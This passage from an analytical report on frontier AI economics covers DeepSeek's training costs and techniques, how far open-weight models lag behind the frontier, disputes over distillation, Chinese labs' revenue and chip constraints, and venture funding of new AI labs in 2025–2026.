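But the $5.6 million covers only the final run. DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. V3 took two main parts of its design from DeepSeek-V2, so DeepSeek had already paid to develop and test them. The total also leaves out salaries, the purchase of the chips, and the cost of a separate reasoning model that V3 learned from in its last stage. At Epoch AI's price of $25,000 for an H100, 2,048 chips would cost $51 million before servers and networks. If final runs took the same share of R&D compute at DeepSeek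 as at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the R&D compute behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million.

V3 may also have been further from the frontier than DeepSeek said. DeepSeek described it as comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading models at the time. *How far behind is open-source AI?* compares models by their scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and matches V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which was almost ten months older.

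### Fewer weights per token and shorter numbers

V3 has 671 billion weights but uses only 5.5% of them for any one token. Most of the weights sit in small sub-networks called experts. In each layer, a router scores the experts for the current token, sends the token to the few with the highest scores, and combines their results. Different tokens go to different experts, so training updates all the weights, but each token needs only a small fraction of the computation. If V3 had used all its weights for every token, pre-training on the same text at the same speed would have cost about $97 million. The real saving is smaller than that suggests, because a model that used all its weights would probably have been better.

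Routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, so the chips that hold those experts are overloaded while others sit idle. Engineers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small correction to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Suppose expert A scores 0.60 and expert B scores 0.58. If A is overloaded and has a correction of −0.03, its score falls to 0.57 and the token goes to B. The correction affects which experts are chosen, but not how much each one's result counts.

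This design saves arithmetic but not memory, since the chips still have to hold all 671 billion weights. DeepSeek reduced the memory needed by doing much of the training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. 8-bit numbers take up half the space, and chips can multiply them faster. But eight bits can represent only 256 different values, compared with 65,536 for 16 bits, and small rounding errors can build up over a long run. DeepSeek therefore kept higher precision for the most sensitive steps. It says it was the first to show that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model.

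DeepSeek also had to work around the H800's slow links to other chips. Its software sends data between chips while they are still calculating, which hides nearly all of the delay.

### DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

DeepSeek took the same approach further in 2026. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger of the two V4 models, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token. It stores the experts' weights as 4-bit numbers and compresses its record of the text so far. When that text is a million tokens long, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needed, and a tenth of the memory for the record.

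Training V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens took about 9.7×10^24 FLOP, three times as much as V3 but about a fiftieth of Grok 4's total. On the same chips and at the same efficiency as V3, it would have cost about $16 million. This estimate leaves out the later stages of training, which may have been substantial. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro beats GPT-5.2, a newer model than Grok 4, on standard reasoning tests but falls slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company estimates that V4-Pro is about three to six months behind the frontier.

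By December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured its lag behind closed models. The lag on a given test is the time between the open model and the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, whose scale stays the same over time. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. By 3 December no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Claude Fable 5.2 led all models with 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

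A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until someone releases a better open model, and then it drops suddenly. It also excludes models that labs use internally before releasing them, so the real lag may be longer.

### Why the lag depends on the test

Most other measurements put open-weight models further behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* compiles results for several kinds of task, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests hacking skills. Other comparisons combine many benchmarks. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, applied the method to 18, and *How far behind are open models?* covers 17, eight of which have private questions.

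| Test | Lag |
|---|---|
| General index, 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
| General index, average from January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| 18 benchmarks, average (Dborin) | just under 5 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 (Epoch AI) | about 7 months |
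| Nine public benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 4 to 6 months |
| Eight private benchmarks (*How far behind are open models?*) | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between public and private benchmarks is probably the most informative, because developers can tune their models to published questions.

Some skills are also harder for a follower to acquire. Mathematics problems and short coding tasks have answers that a computer can check, so a lab can train its model on them cheaply. Breaking into a computer system takes many steps in an unfamiliar setting, and training data for it is scarcer. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but was still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

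Timing accounts for some of the difference too. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity figure in October, before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Trends in the lag are a poor basis for forecasts. In June 2026 Dborin found that the gap on Artificial Analysis's main index had been shrinking for two years, and that a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December. But the average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat, and on 3 December Raschka measured a lag of three months. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

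A lag of seven months is short given how much less the Chinese labs spend. At fivefold growth a year, the largest training runs of seven months ago used about 40% as much compute as today's. Chinese labs use a far smaller fraction than that, so their lag can't be the main reason they spend so little.

### Why following costs less

Suppose a frontier lab spends $200 million testing ten promising ideas at a useful scale, at $20 million each, and two succeed. A follower that learns which two can repeat those tests for $40 million.

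Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released a model that solved harder problems by reasoning at length before it answered, but published little about how it trained the model. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, the following January, which put it 130 days behind OpenAI by Raschka's measure.

Chinese labs also learn from published research, including each other's. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method that Jordan and colleagues published in 2024 and Moonshot researchers then adapted for large models. DeepSeek also publishes much of its own work, so a competitor can adopt its routing and 8-bit training without paying for all the failed attempts.

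These savings shrink as a follower gets closer to the frontier, because there are fewer proven ideas left to copy.

### The dispute over distillation

A follower can copy skills as well as ideas by training on a stronger model's answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, trained separate V4 models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to imitate them. A lab that owns the stronger model can see the probability that model assigned to every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the text, so it gets less information from each answer.

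OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to train competing models. Anthropic says MiniMax broke this rule in more than 13 million exchanges with Claude, according to Denain and Wu. It also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of doing the same on a smaller scale.

Exchanges on this scale could not replace pre-training. If each produced 2,000 tokens, MiniMax would have collected 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2% of the text DeepSeek used for V3. They could matter far more in the last stages of training, when a fairly small number of good examples can teach a model how to reason or use tools. At $15 per million tokens, 26 billion would cost $390,000, compared with the $141 million MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

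In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. When DeepSeek published its R1 research in *Nature* that September, its researchers told the journal's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained text written by other AI systems.

That explanation is reasonable, and it makes some of the evidence hard to interpret. Andon Labs, an AI testing company, found that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu give this little weight, because GLM-5 could have picked up the name from AI-written text on the web. Anthropic's evidence is stronger, because the company can see who uses its service and what they ask. But Anthropic is accusing competitors, and a count of exchanges doesn't show what MiniMax did with the answers or how much its models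 improved.

DeepSeek saved money on V3's training run by doing less arithmetic for each token and using its chips efficiently, so distillation can't explain the run's low cost. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs will gain an advantage by training directly on users' feedback. If they do, distillation may become less useful, because a competitor can't collect that feedback by asking the model questions.

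### Small budgets and even smaller revenue

In the years they disclosed, MiniMax spent $141 million on R&D compute and Z.ai spent $216 million, excluding machines Z.ai owned. OpenAI spent 14 times their combined total on R&D compute in 2024.

Even the two Chinese budgets were far larger than the labs' sales could support. Z.ai, then called Zhipu AI, lost 2.36 billion yuan on revenue of 191 million yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Caixin Global (2025). By the end of that year, several other Chinese startups had stopped trying to build general-purpose models because following the frontier already cost too much.

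Z.ai's annualised revenue rose from $74 million in January 2026 to $1.6 billion in August, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). But Epoch AI found in October that the six leading Chinese companies together still earned only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The table gives the estimates for each company from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, a Chinese news article on Epoch AI's findings.

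| Company | Annualised AI revenue, about September 2026 (US$ billion) |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 65 |
| OpenAI | 40 |
| ByteDance | 4 |
| Alibaba | 2.4 |
| Z.ai | 1.8 |
| Moonshot | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 1 |
| MiniMax | 0.8 |

DeepSeek's figure is uncertain. China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026) puts it at $500 million, although using that figure would hardly change the total. The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mostly cover access to their models. They leave out most of what AI adds to ByteDance's advertising and Alibaba's cloud business, so both companies probably gain much more from their models than the table shows.

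The Chinese labs have plenty of users. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in July 2026, the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among models, were all Chinese. But anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it, so its developer has little control over the price.

Other companies can quickly take business from a lab that releases its model's weights. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai put GLM 5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released the weights. A day later, 12 other companies were selling the same model, and by 15 September there were 26, eight of them cheaper than Z.ai. Total use of the model grew by 17% over those 20 days, but Z.ai's share of it fell from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek receives about 8% of what customers spend on its models, according to 张.

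Moonshot is trying to get a larger share of the money other companies make by selling access to its models. Its licence for Kimi K3 requires any company that sells access to the model and has more than $20 million in annual revenue to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot has reportedly asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3. The licence may be hard to enforce, because American copyright generally protects only human work, and an automated process produces a model's weights.

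Consumer apps don't make up the difference. In the first nine months of 2025, about 6% of MiniMax's app users paid, roughly the same share as for ChatGPT. But Chinese subscriptions are cheaper, and the apps' gross margin was only 4.7%.

Investors have nevertheless given the Chinese labs much more to spend. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网. DeepSeek, which long relied on its founder's hedge fund, is now preparing to list its shares in Shanghai. The 2026 total is only about a fifth of the $141 billion that Anthropic alone had raised before its listing.

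### Export controls and Huawei's chips

Chinese labs can't freely spend this money on the best chips. Since October 2022, companies have needed an American licence to sell the most powerful accelerators to China. The original rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and link speed, so Nvidia could still sell the H800, which matched the H100's peak speed but had slower links. A year later the US government dropped the test for link speed, which ended sales of the H800. Further rules restrict high-bandwidth memory and the equipment for making advanced chips. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which makes it harder to produce fast processors in large numbers.

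The American government has since relaxed part of the ban. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. He did not allow sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* reports that access to the H200 appears to be easing, with shipments from August 2026, and that Chinese companies also use advanced chips in other countries.

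Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. It announced a peak of 1×10^15 FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic for the Ascend 950, its chip for 2026. That is about half the speed of an H200 and less than a quarter that of a B200. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a Huawei system with 384 older Ascend chips had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-GPU GB200 system but used nearly four times as much electricity. China has plenty of electricity, but systems this large also take far more of its limited chip production.

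Meituan, a Chinese company best known for food delivery, says it trained a model with 1.6 trillion weights entirely on Chinese chips, according to Fortune. Most Chinese labs have been slower to switch. Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job postings at six Chinese AI companies and found that the companies still rely on Nvidia while they explore domestic chips.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Larger companies have also struggled to obtain AI chips. Tencent's capital spending fell during 2025 for this reason, according to Rhodium Group.

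Rhodium Group concludes that Chinese companies are now limited by money as well as chips. It expects them to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, compared with about $800 billion in the United States. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together spent more cash than their businesses generated in the first half of the year. Rhodium Group expects the Chinese state to keep putting its money mainly into chips rather than frontier labs, so the labs' growth will probably depend on whether investors keep buying their shares.

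## New labs and the venture capital behind them

Outside China, most new labs have relied on venture capital, which is investment in young private companies in exchange for shares. Venture investors expect most of these companies to fail and hope that a few huge successes will make up for the losses. Since 2023, several new labs have raised a billion dollars or more in a single round, in some cases before they had a product.

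### A record year for a few companies

American startups raised $515.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 44% more than in any earlier full year, according to NVCA (2026), the trade association of American venture investors.

| Period | Venture investment in US companies (US$ billion) | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 320 | about 65% |
| First half of 2026 | 412.7 | 86% |
| First nine months of 2026 | 515.8 | 82.7% |

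SiliconANGLE's *US venture funding hits $412.7B in first half as AI deals dominate* (2026) gives the half-year figures and compares them with 2025. The 2025 share comes from PitchBook's *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook*, published shortly before the end of 2025.

A few rounds account for much of the record. The five largest deals made up 73.2% of the $267.2 billion raised in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook and NVCA's *PitchBook-NVCA Venture Monitor* (2026). Those deals totaled about $196 billion, including OpenAI's $122 billion round, which was 46% of the quarter's total. Rounds of $100 million or more made up 87.5% of US venture funding in the first half of the year, according to The Next Web's *Megadeals took 87.5% of US venture dollars* (2026).

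Venture funding was less concentrated in the third quarter. American investment fell to $98.4 billion, and AI's share of it dropped to about 70%, based on the difference between the half-year and nine-month totals. Worldwide, AI companies raised $102 billion of the $159 billion total, according to Crunchbase data in International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026). A record 27 companies raised at least $1 billion each, but together took only about a third of the total. The two largest rounds, of $5 billion each, went to the data company Databricks and to Safe Superintelligence, a lab which has no product.

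Venture funds can't have supplied most of this money. American funds raised $108.5 billion from their own backers in the nine months to September, about a fifth of what startups received. They can also spend money raised in earlier years, but the largest rounds depend on other investors. Amazon, SoftBank and Nvidia promised about nine-tenths of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, are another source. Singapore's GIC helped lead a $30 billion round for Anthropic in February 2026. International Business Times reports that by November OpenAI was close to raising another $30 billion with support from investors in the United Arab Emirates.

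Funds of at least $500 million took 78.1% of the money that American venture funds raised, while first-time funds took about 4.5%. A new lab that wants billions therefore needs backing from one of a fairly small group of funds, states and technology companies.

### How much compute $2 billion rents

Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI each raised about $2 billion in a single round in 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, $2 billion rents about 114,000 H100s for a year. But rental prices rose in 2026, and Anthropic's lease from SpaceX works out to about $3.20 an hour for the computing power of one H100. At that price, $2 billion rents the equivalent of about 71,000 H100s for a year.

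| Size of round (US$ billion) | H100e for one year at $2 an hour | At $3.20 an hour | Time Anthropic took to spend the same on compute, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57,000 | 36,000 | 9 days |
| 2 | 114,000 | 71,000 | 19 days |
| 5 | 285,000 | 178,000 | 46 days |
| 12 | 685,000 | 428,000 | 112 days |

The table overstates how far a new lab's money would go, because it assumes that the lab spends all of it on compute, with none going to staff. It also uses Anthropic's current spending, which Epoch AI finds is growing fourfold a year. If that growth continued for another year, Anthropic would spend $2 billion on compute in less than five days.

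A lab with $2 billion for compute could still pay for a training run as large as Grok 4's, but only if it already knew what to train. If it spent 9.6% of that budget on final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, it would have $192 million for one. At $2 per GPU-hour and 35% utilisation, that buys 1.2×10^26 FLOP, about a quarter of Grok 4's total. At MiniMax's share of 22.6%, the lab could buy 2.8×10^26 FLOP.

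At a lab that follows the frontier, $2 billion would last much longer. Z.ai spent $216 million on R&D compute in a year, so $2 billion would cover about nine years of compute at that rate. A newcomer that is as good at following as the Chinese labs can probably afford to stay some months behind the leaders for a while. The cases below describe what five labs did with sums of this size.

### Inflection: a good model without a business

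Inflection got closer to the frontier than a lab with its budget could today. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. In June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion, three times what Anthropic spent on compute that year, from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia.

Inflection planned a cluster of 22,000 H100s and trained its second model, Inflection-2, on 5,000 of them. In March 2024 it released Inflection-2.5, which it reported reached 94% of GPT-4's average performance with 40% of the training compute. GPT-4 was a year old by then, so Inflection was about a year behind by its own measure.

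Revenue was the bigger problem, because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had about a million daily users but they didn't pay. Less than two weeks after the release, Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the roughly 70 employees left for Microsoft. Inflection then turned to AI software for businesses and gave up competing at the frontier.

Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and partly for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Nvidia's later deal with Groq has a similar structure. Inflection's investors reportedly got back 1.1 to 1.5 times what they had put in. A $650 million payment could not easily have covered that unless much of the $1.3 billion Inflection had raised came as computing credits or was still unspent.

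### When a hiring deal pays investors

Other AI developers soon made similar deals. In June 2024 Amazon hired the founders and many of the staff of Adept, which was building AI agents. Two months later Google rehired two former researchers who had founded the chatbot company Character.AI, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. In such deals, the large company gets a working team within days, and the licence fee lets the startup pay its investors. The startup usually survives in name, but one fewer company is trying to build frontier models.

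Investors can't count on such a payment, because a rival can hire people one at a time instead. Meta reportedly offered to buy Safe Superintelligence in 2025 and was turned down. It then hired the lab's chief executive, Daniel Gross. Thinking Machines lost one co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, to Meta in 2025 and two more, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, to OpenAI in January 2026. No licence deal accompanied these departures. A buyer has much less reason to pay the investors when it wants only two or three people than when it wants most of the team at once and the founders agree to go.

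### Mistral: a European supplier with its own data centres

Two former Meta researchers and one from DeepMind started Mistral in Paris in 2023, and the company has stayed independent. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion ($2 billion), one of the three largest rounds of that quarter (Chauhan, 2025, *AI venture funding continued to surge in third quarter, data shows*). ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, invested €1.3 billion of that for about 11% of the company. ASML doesn't make accelerators, so its investment didn't include a supply of chips.

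Mistral decided to own some of its compute. In March 2026 it borrowed $830 million from banks to equip a data centre near Paris with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. These have the computing power of about 31,000 H100s, or 2.6% of what Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. Mistral also planned a site in Sweden and aimed for 200 megawatts of capacity in Europe by the end of 2027. OpenAI had that much at the end of 2023, although Mistral's newer chips will provide far more computing power per megawatt.

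Mistral has released many models, most of them open-weight. It trained one of the largest, Mistral Large 3, on 3,000 Nvidia H200s and released it in December 2025. Using that many chips for three months would cost about $13 million at $2 per chip per hour. A year later, the best open-weight model was Chinese, and Mistral was well behind the frontier.

Mistral can still earn money with a somewhat weaker model. It sells to European governments, banks and manufacturers, some of which want models and data centres that no American company controls. Its annualised revenue had passed $400 million by early 2026. Those customers may accept lower quality, and Mistral can run such a model on far fewer chips. But if the gap in quality grows too wide, the extra they will pay for independence may not make up for it.

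### Safe Superintelligence: billions before a product

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, started Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Gross and Daniel Levy. The lab intended to build safe superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, without selling lesser products first. Sutskever believes that making current language models larger brings diminishing returns and is looking for a different way for AI to learn, according to 余 (2026), in *英伟达向伊利亚·苏茨克维尔的AI公司SSI投资数十亿美元*.

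Safe Superintelligence has raised more than $7 billion, at a valuation of $32 billion, from investors such as Alphabet, Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz. At the end of July 2026 it had not released any notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). It had just over 50 employees in August, so investors had put in well over $100 million per employee.

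Most of that money came from Nvidia, which invested about $5 billion in July. SSI expects the deal to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). SSI had relied mainly on Google's TPUs, so Nvidia also won a customer from its strongest competitor in chips. Nvidia had seen some of SSI's secret research before it invested, so its investment is better evidence of progress than an outsider's would be. But Nvidia also expects to sell SSI many GPUs, so it could profit even if the research achieved little.

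Investors were pressing SSI to show progress towards a product, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). One of them, Gavin Baker, said in late August that the first model was days away. Outside experts thought it might be able to change its own weights while reading a document. Today's models keep their weights fixed after training and lose what they read when the conversation ends. A model that kept learning might need less training on huge fleets of chips, which would weaken the leaders' advantage in compute.

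These descriptions of SSI's model are rumours, and some of the enthusiasm comes from an investor in the company. Still, a better method is probably the only way for a lab SSI's size to overtake the leaders. But larger labs would start copying the method as soon as they understood it, and SSI would need far more chips to serve customers at their scale.

### Thinking Machines and Reflection: narrower aims

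Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. Five months later it raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion, from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and AMD.

Thinking Machines' first product, Tinker, adapts other companies' open-weight models to a customer's purpose. The customer supplies the data and decides how to train the model, and Thinking Machines runs the training on its own cluster. Tinker trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, so many customers can share one copy of the model. The service needs far less compute than building a frontier model, because other companies have already done the pre-training.

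Tinker may be only a first step. In March 2026, Nvidia invested in Thinking Machines, and the lab agreed to install at least one gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems from 2027. 余 describes this as the same combination of money and compute that Nvidia later offered SSI. Renting a gigawatt would cost $10 billion to $13 billion a year, at least five times the lab's entire first round. Thinking Machines will have to raise far more money, earn it from customers, or install the chips slowly.

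Two former DeepMind researchers, Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou, founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build coding agents. In October 2025 it raised $2 billion in a round led by Nvidia and set out to build American open-weight models to compete with DeepSeek's. KPMG's *Global VC investment rises in Q3'25* (2025) mentions the company alongside Anthropic, xAI and Mistral, which had all raised more than $1 billion. Reflection's aim is narrower than OpenAI's only in how it releases its models, since a strong open-weight model is no cheaper to train than a closed one. In December 2026 Reflection did not yet lead in American open-weight models, the best of which was Amazon's Ergo.

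### Why investors keep funding challengers

An investor can accept a very small chance of success because the possible payoff is so large. Suppose a fund pays $2 billion for a sixth of a lab worth $12 billion, and later rounds shrink the stake to about 4%. If the lab became as valuable as Anthropic was when it listed, at $1.5 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion. A 3.2% chance of that result would let the fund break even on average, even if it lost everything otherwise. If failure ended in a hiring deal that returned half the money, a 1.6% chance would be enough. Investors also want a profit, so they need better odds than these, but success can still be far from certain.

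Nvidia has another motive, because every new lab is a possible customer that doesn't design its own chips. Charles Fisher, chief financial officer of the cloud company Lambda, said Nvidia wants to do business with "the next Anthropic and OpenAI". His remark appeared in a partner-sponsored article in The Information, and Lambda sells access to Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia has invested in at least three of the five labs above, which supports his claim.

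Recent funding also supports the argument. Of the eight companies that raised $3 billion or more in the third quarter of 2026, five were less than four years old. KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026) notes that Jeff Bezos's startup Prometheus had raised $12 billion by June. At the prices above, even $12 billion would rent at most 685,000 H100e for a year, about two-fifths of what OpenAI was using in December 2025.

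But few people count as a "credible challenger". The lead researchers at all five labs had worked at DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. Worldwide, the number of venture deals fell by 23% while total funding over nine months rose to $698 billion, according to *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026). Teams that failed to raise money are also rarely recorded, so a list of funded labs makes funding look easier to get than it is.

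### Why the money has not bought a place at the frontier

None of the five labs had a top-three model on Artificial Analysis's index in November 2026. The Information reports that OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of AI startups' revenue, which leaves newcomers dependent on investors for longer.

A new lab doesn't have to raise all the money it needs in its first round. Anthropic, too, began with much smaller sums, and used each model to attract the customers and investors who paid for the next. A newcomer can try the same, but it has to grow faster than the companies it is chasing. Suppose a lab spends $2 billion a year on compute and the leader spends $40 billion. Even if the leader's spending only doubled each year, well below its present rate, the newcomer would have to multiply its own by 5.4 every year to catch up in three years, when both would be spending $320 billion a year.

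xAI came close to the frontier within two years, but it did so by spending much more than these labs have raised, and it later needed SpaceX's money to continue. The five cases are too few to show that a smaller sum can never be enough. Reflection has also had its $2 billion for little more than a year and SSI its money from Nvidia for only about five months, so much of SSI's new compute may not have arrived yet. What the evidence supports is more limited. One or two billion dollars is enough for serious research, a specialised product or a model some way behind the best, and a lab needs either a much better method or a series of much larger rounds to go further.

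### The fall in AI shares and what it did to funding

Shares in AI companies fell sharply in autumn 2026. The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5% on 5 November, The Next Web reported that month in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to a December article in 24/7 Wall St., and AI shares dropped again on 4 December. Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending and possible delays to data centres.

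Falling share prices affect private labs partly because investors value these labs by comparison with listed companies. In the example above, if a leading lab were worth $750 billion instead of $1.5 trillion, the fund would need a 6.4% chance of success, double the earlier figure. Suppliers that invest in labs may also become more cautious when their own shares fall.

Private funding has shown little sign of collapse so far. Notable American rounds came to $5.8 billion in the week ending 7 November, which included the worst day, according to AlleyWatch's *The Weekly Notable Startup Funding Report* (2026). AlleyWatch counted $1.1 billion two weeks later and $9.5 billion in the week ending 5 December. All American rounds together averaged about $7.6 billion a week in the third quarter.

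These weekly totals are weak evidence either way. One large round can multiply a week's total, and investors often agree on terms long before the company announces the round. The December count also lists the same three leading deals as the one two weeks earlier, so the two counts may overlap. The broader statistics from PitchBook, Crunchbase and KPMG end in September, before the decline.

Anthropic's listing, which raised $81.3 billion two weeks after the worst day of the sell-off, is clearer evidence that the leading labs could still raise money. The same investors might be less willing to back a lab without revenue, but the sell-off lasted only a few weeks, which is too short to tell.

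Borrowing had already become much more expensive for specialised cloud companies. American venture debt set a record in 2025, for the second year in a row, according to PitchBook's *Venture Monitor*. But by late October 2026, CoreWeave's bonds yielded 15%, according to an analysis by the newsletter Newcomer, cited by Dominguez. The yield is what a buyer earns at the bond's market price, and it roughly indicates the rate CoreWeave would have to pay on new debt. Newcomer calculates that the company's business needs a rate closer to 6%. Firmus, another data centre builder, withdrew its planned share sale. The newsletter attributes this to rising interest rates, and its figures predate the sharpest fall in shares, so the sell-off can't have caused all of this.

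New labs pay for cloud companies' expensive debt through the rent on chips. On a $25,000 chip bought entirely with borrowed money, interest comes to 43 cents an hour at 15% and 17 cents at 6%. If the cloud company passed on the whole difference, a rental price of $2 an hour would rise to $2.26, and $2 billion would rent 101,000 H100s for a year instead of 114,000.

A cloud company can avoid much of this increase if its customer is a safe borrower. Nebius, for example, can borrow against Meta's credit because Meta has promised to buy any capacity that Nebius doesn't sell to others. That promise may also help startups, since Nebius can build before they sign contracts. But Meta can put its own needs first when deciding how much risk to take, and a lab with two billion dollars and no revenue can't make a similar promise.

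## How many companies can stay at the frontier

The table compares how the companies in the cases above get their money and chips, and where each stood in late 2026. Model ranks are from Artificial Analysis's index in November.

| Case | Source of money | Source of chips | Owned or rented | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Profits on chip sales | Own designs | Sells them | Supplies about two-thirds of AI computing power |
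| Groq | Venture capital, then Nvidia's licence fee | Own design | Owned | Lost its leaders to Nvidia |
| Cerebras | Share sale; OpenAI's contract and loan | Own design | Sells some, rents out others | Independent, but relies on OpenAI |
| Google | Advertising, cloud and other businesses | Mostly own TPUs | Owned | Third-ranked model; sells TPUs to rivals |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud | Own Trainium, Nvidia | Owned | Best American open-weight model, none near the top |
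| OpenAI | Customers, investors, chip suppliers | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, Amazon | Almost all rented | Second-ranked model |
| Anthropic | Customers, investors, supplier-backed debt | Google, Amazon, Nvidia, AMD | Almost all rented | Top-ranked model |
| xAI | Musk's investors, then SpaceX | Nvidia | Owned, partly leased to Anthropic | Behind the three leaders |
| Meta | Advertising | Mostly Nvidia | Mostly owned | Behind the three leaders |
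| DeepSeek and other Chinese labs | A hedge fund, share sales, parent companies | Mostly Nvidia, some Huawei | Both | Best open-weight model, about three months behind |
| New labs | Venture capital, Nvidia | Mostly Nvidia | Mostly rented | None in the top three |

The amount of compute fits the ranking better than chip ownership or a rich parent does, since the three leaders probably also had the most compute at the end of 2025. The top two labs rent almost all of their chips, while Meta and xAI own most of the chips they use. Meta and Amazon also have huge incomes, but neither is among the three leaders.

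### How many firms the revenue can support

A company can stay at the frontier only while someone pays its fixed costs. A simple estimate of how many can do so assumes that N identical firms share the market equally. Customers spend R a year in total, and the firms keep a fraction m of it, the gross margin, after paying for inference. Each firm spends F a year on research, training and staff. It breaks even when its share of the gross profit, mR ÷ N, equals F, so the number that can survive is about

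N = mR ÷ F

With total revenue of $100 billion a year, a gross margin of 60% and annual fixed costs of $15 billion per firm, the firms have $60 billion of gross profit to share, which is enough to cover the fixed costs of four. If a fifth entered, each would get $12 billion and lose $3 billion a year until one gave up.

The margin depends on the number of firms, because competition usually lowers prices. If the fourth firm's arrival cut the margin to 45%, there would be room for only three. In the extreme case, which economists call Bertrand competition, firms with identical products undercut each other until the price just covers the cost of serving a customer. None can then recover its fixed costs, and eventually only one remains. Labs can avoid this if their models differ, or if none has enough chips to serve everyone.

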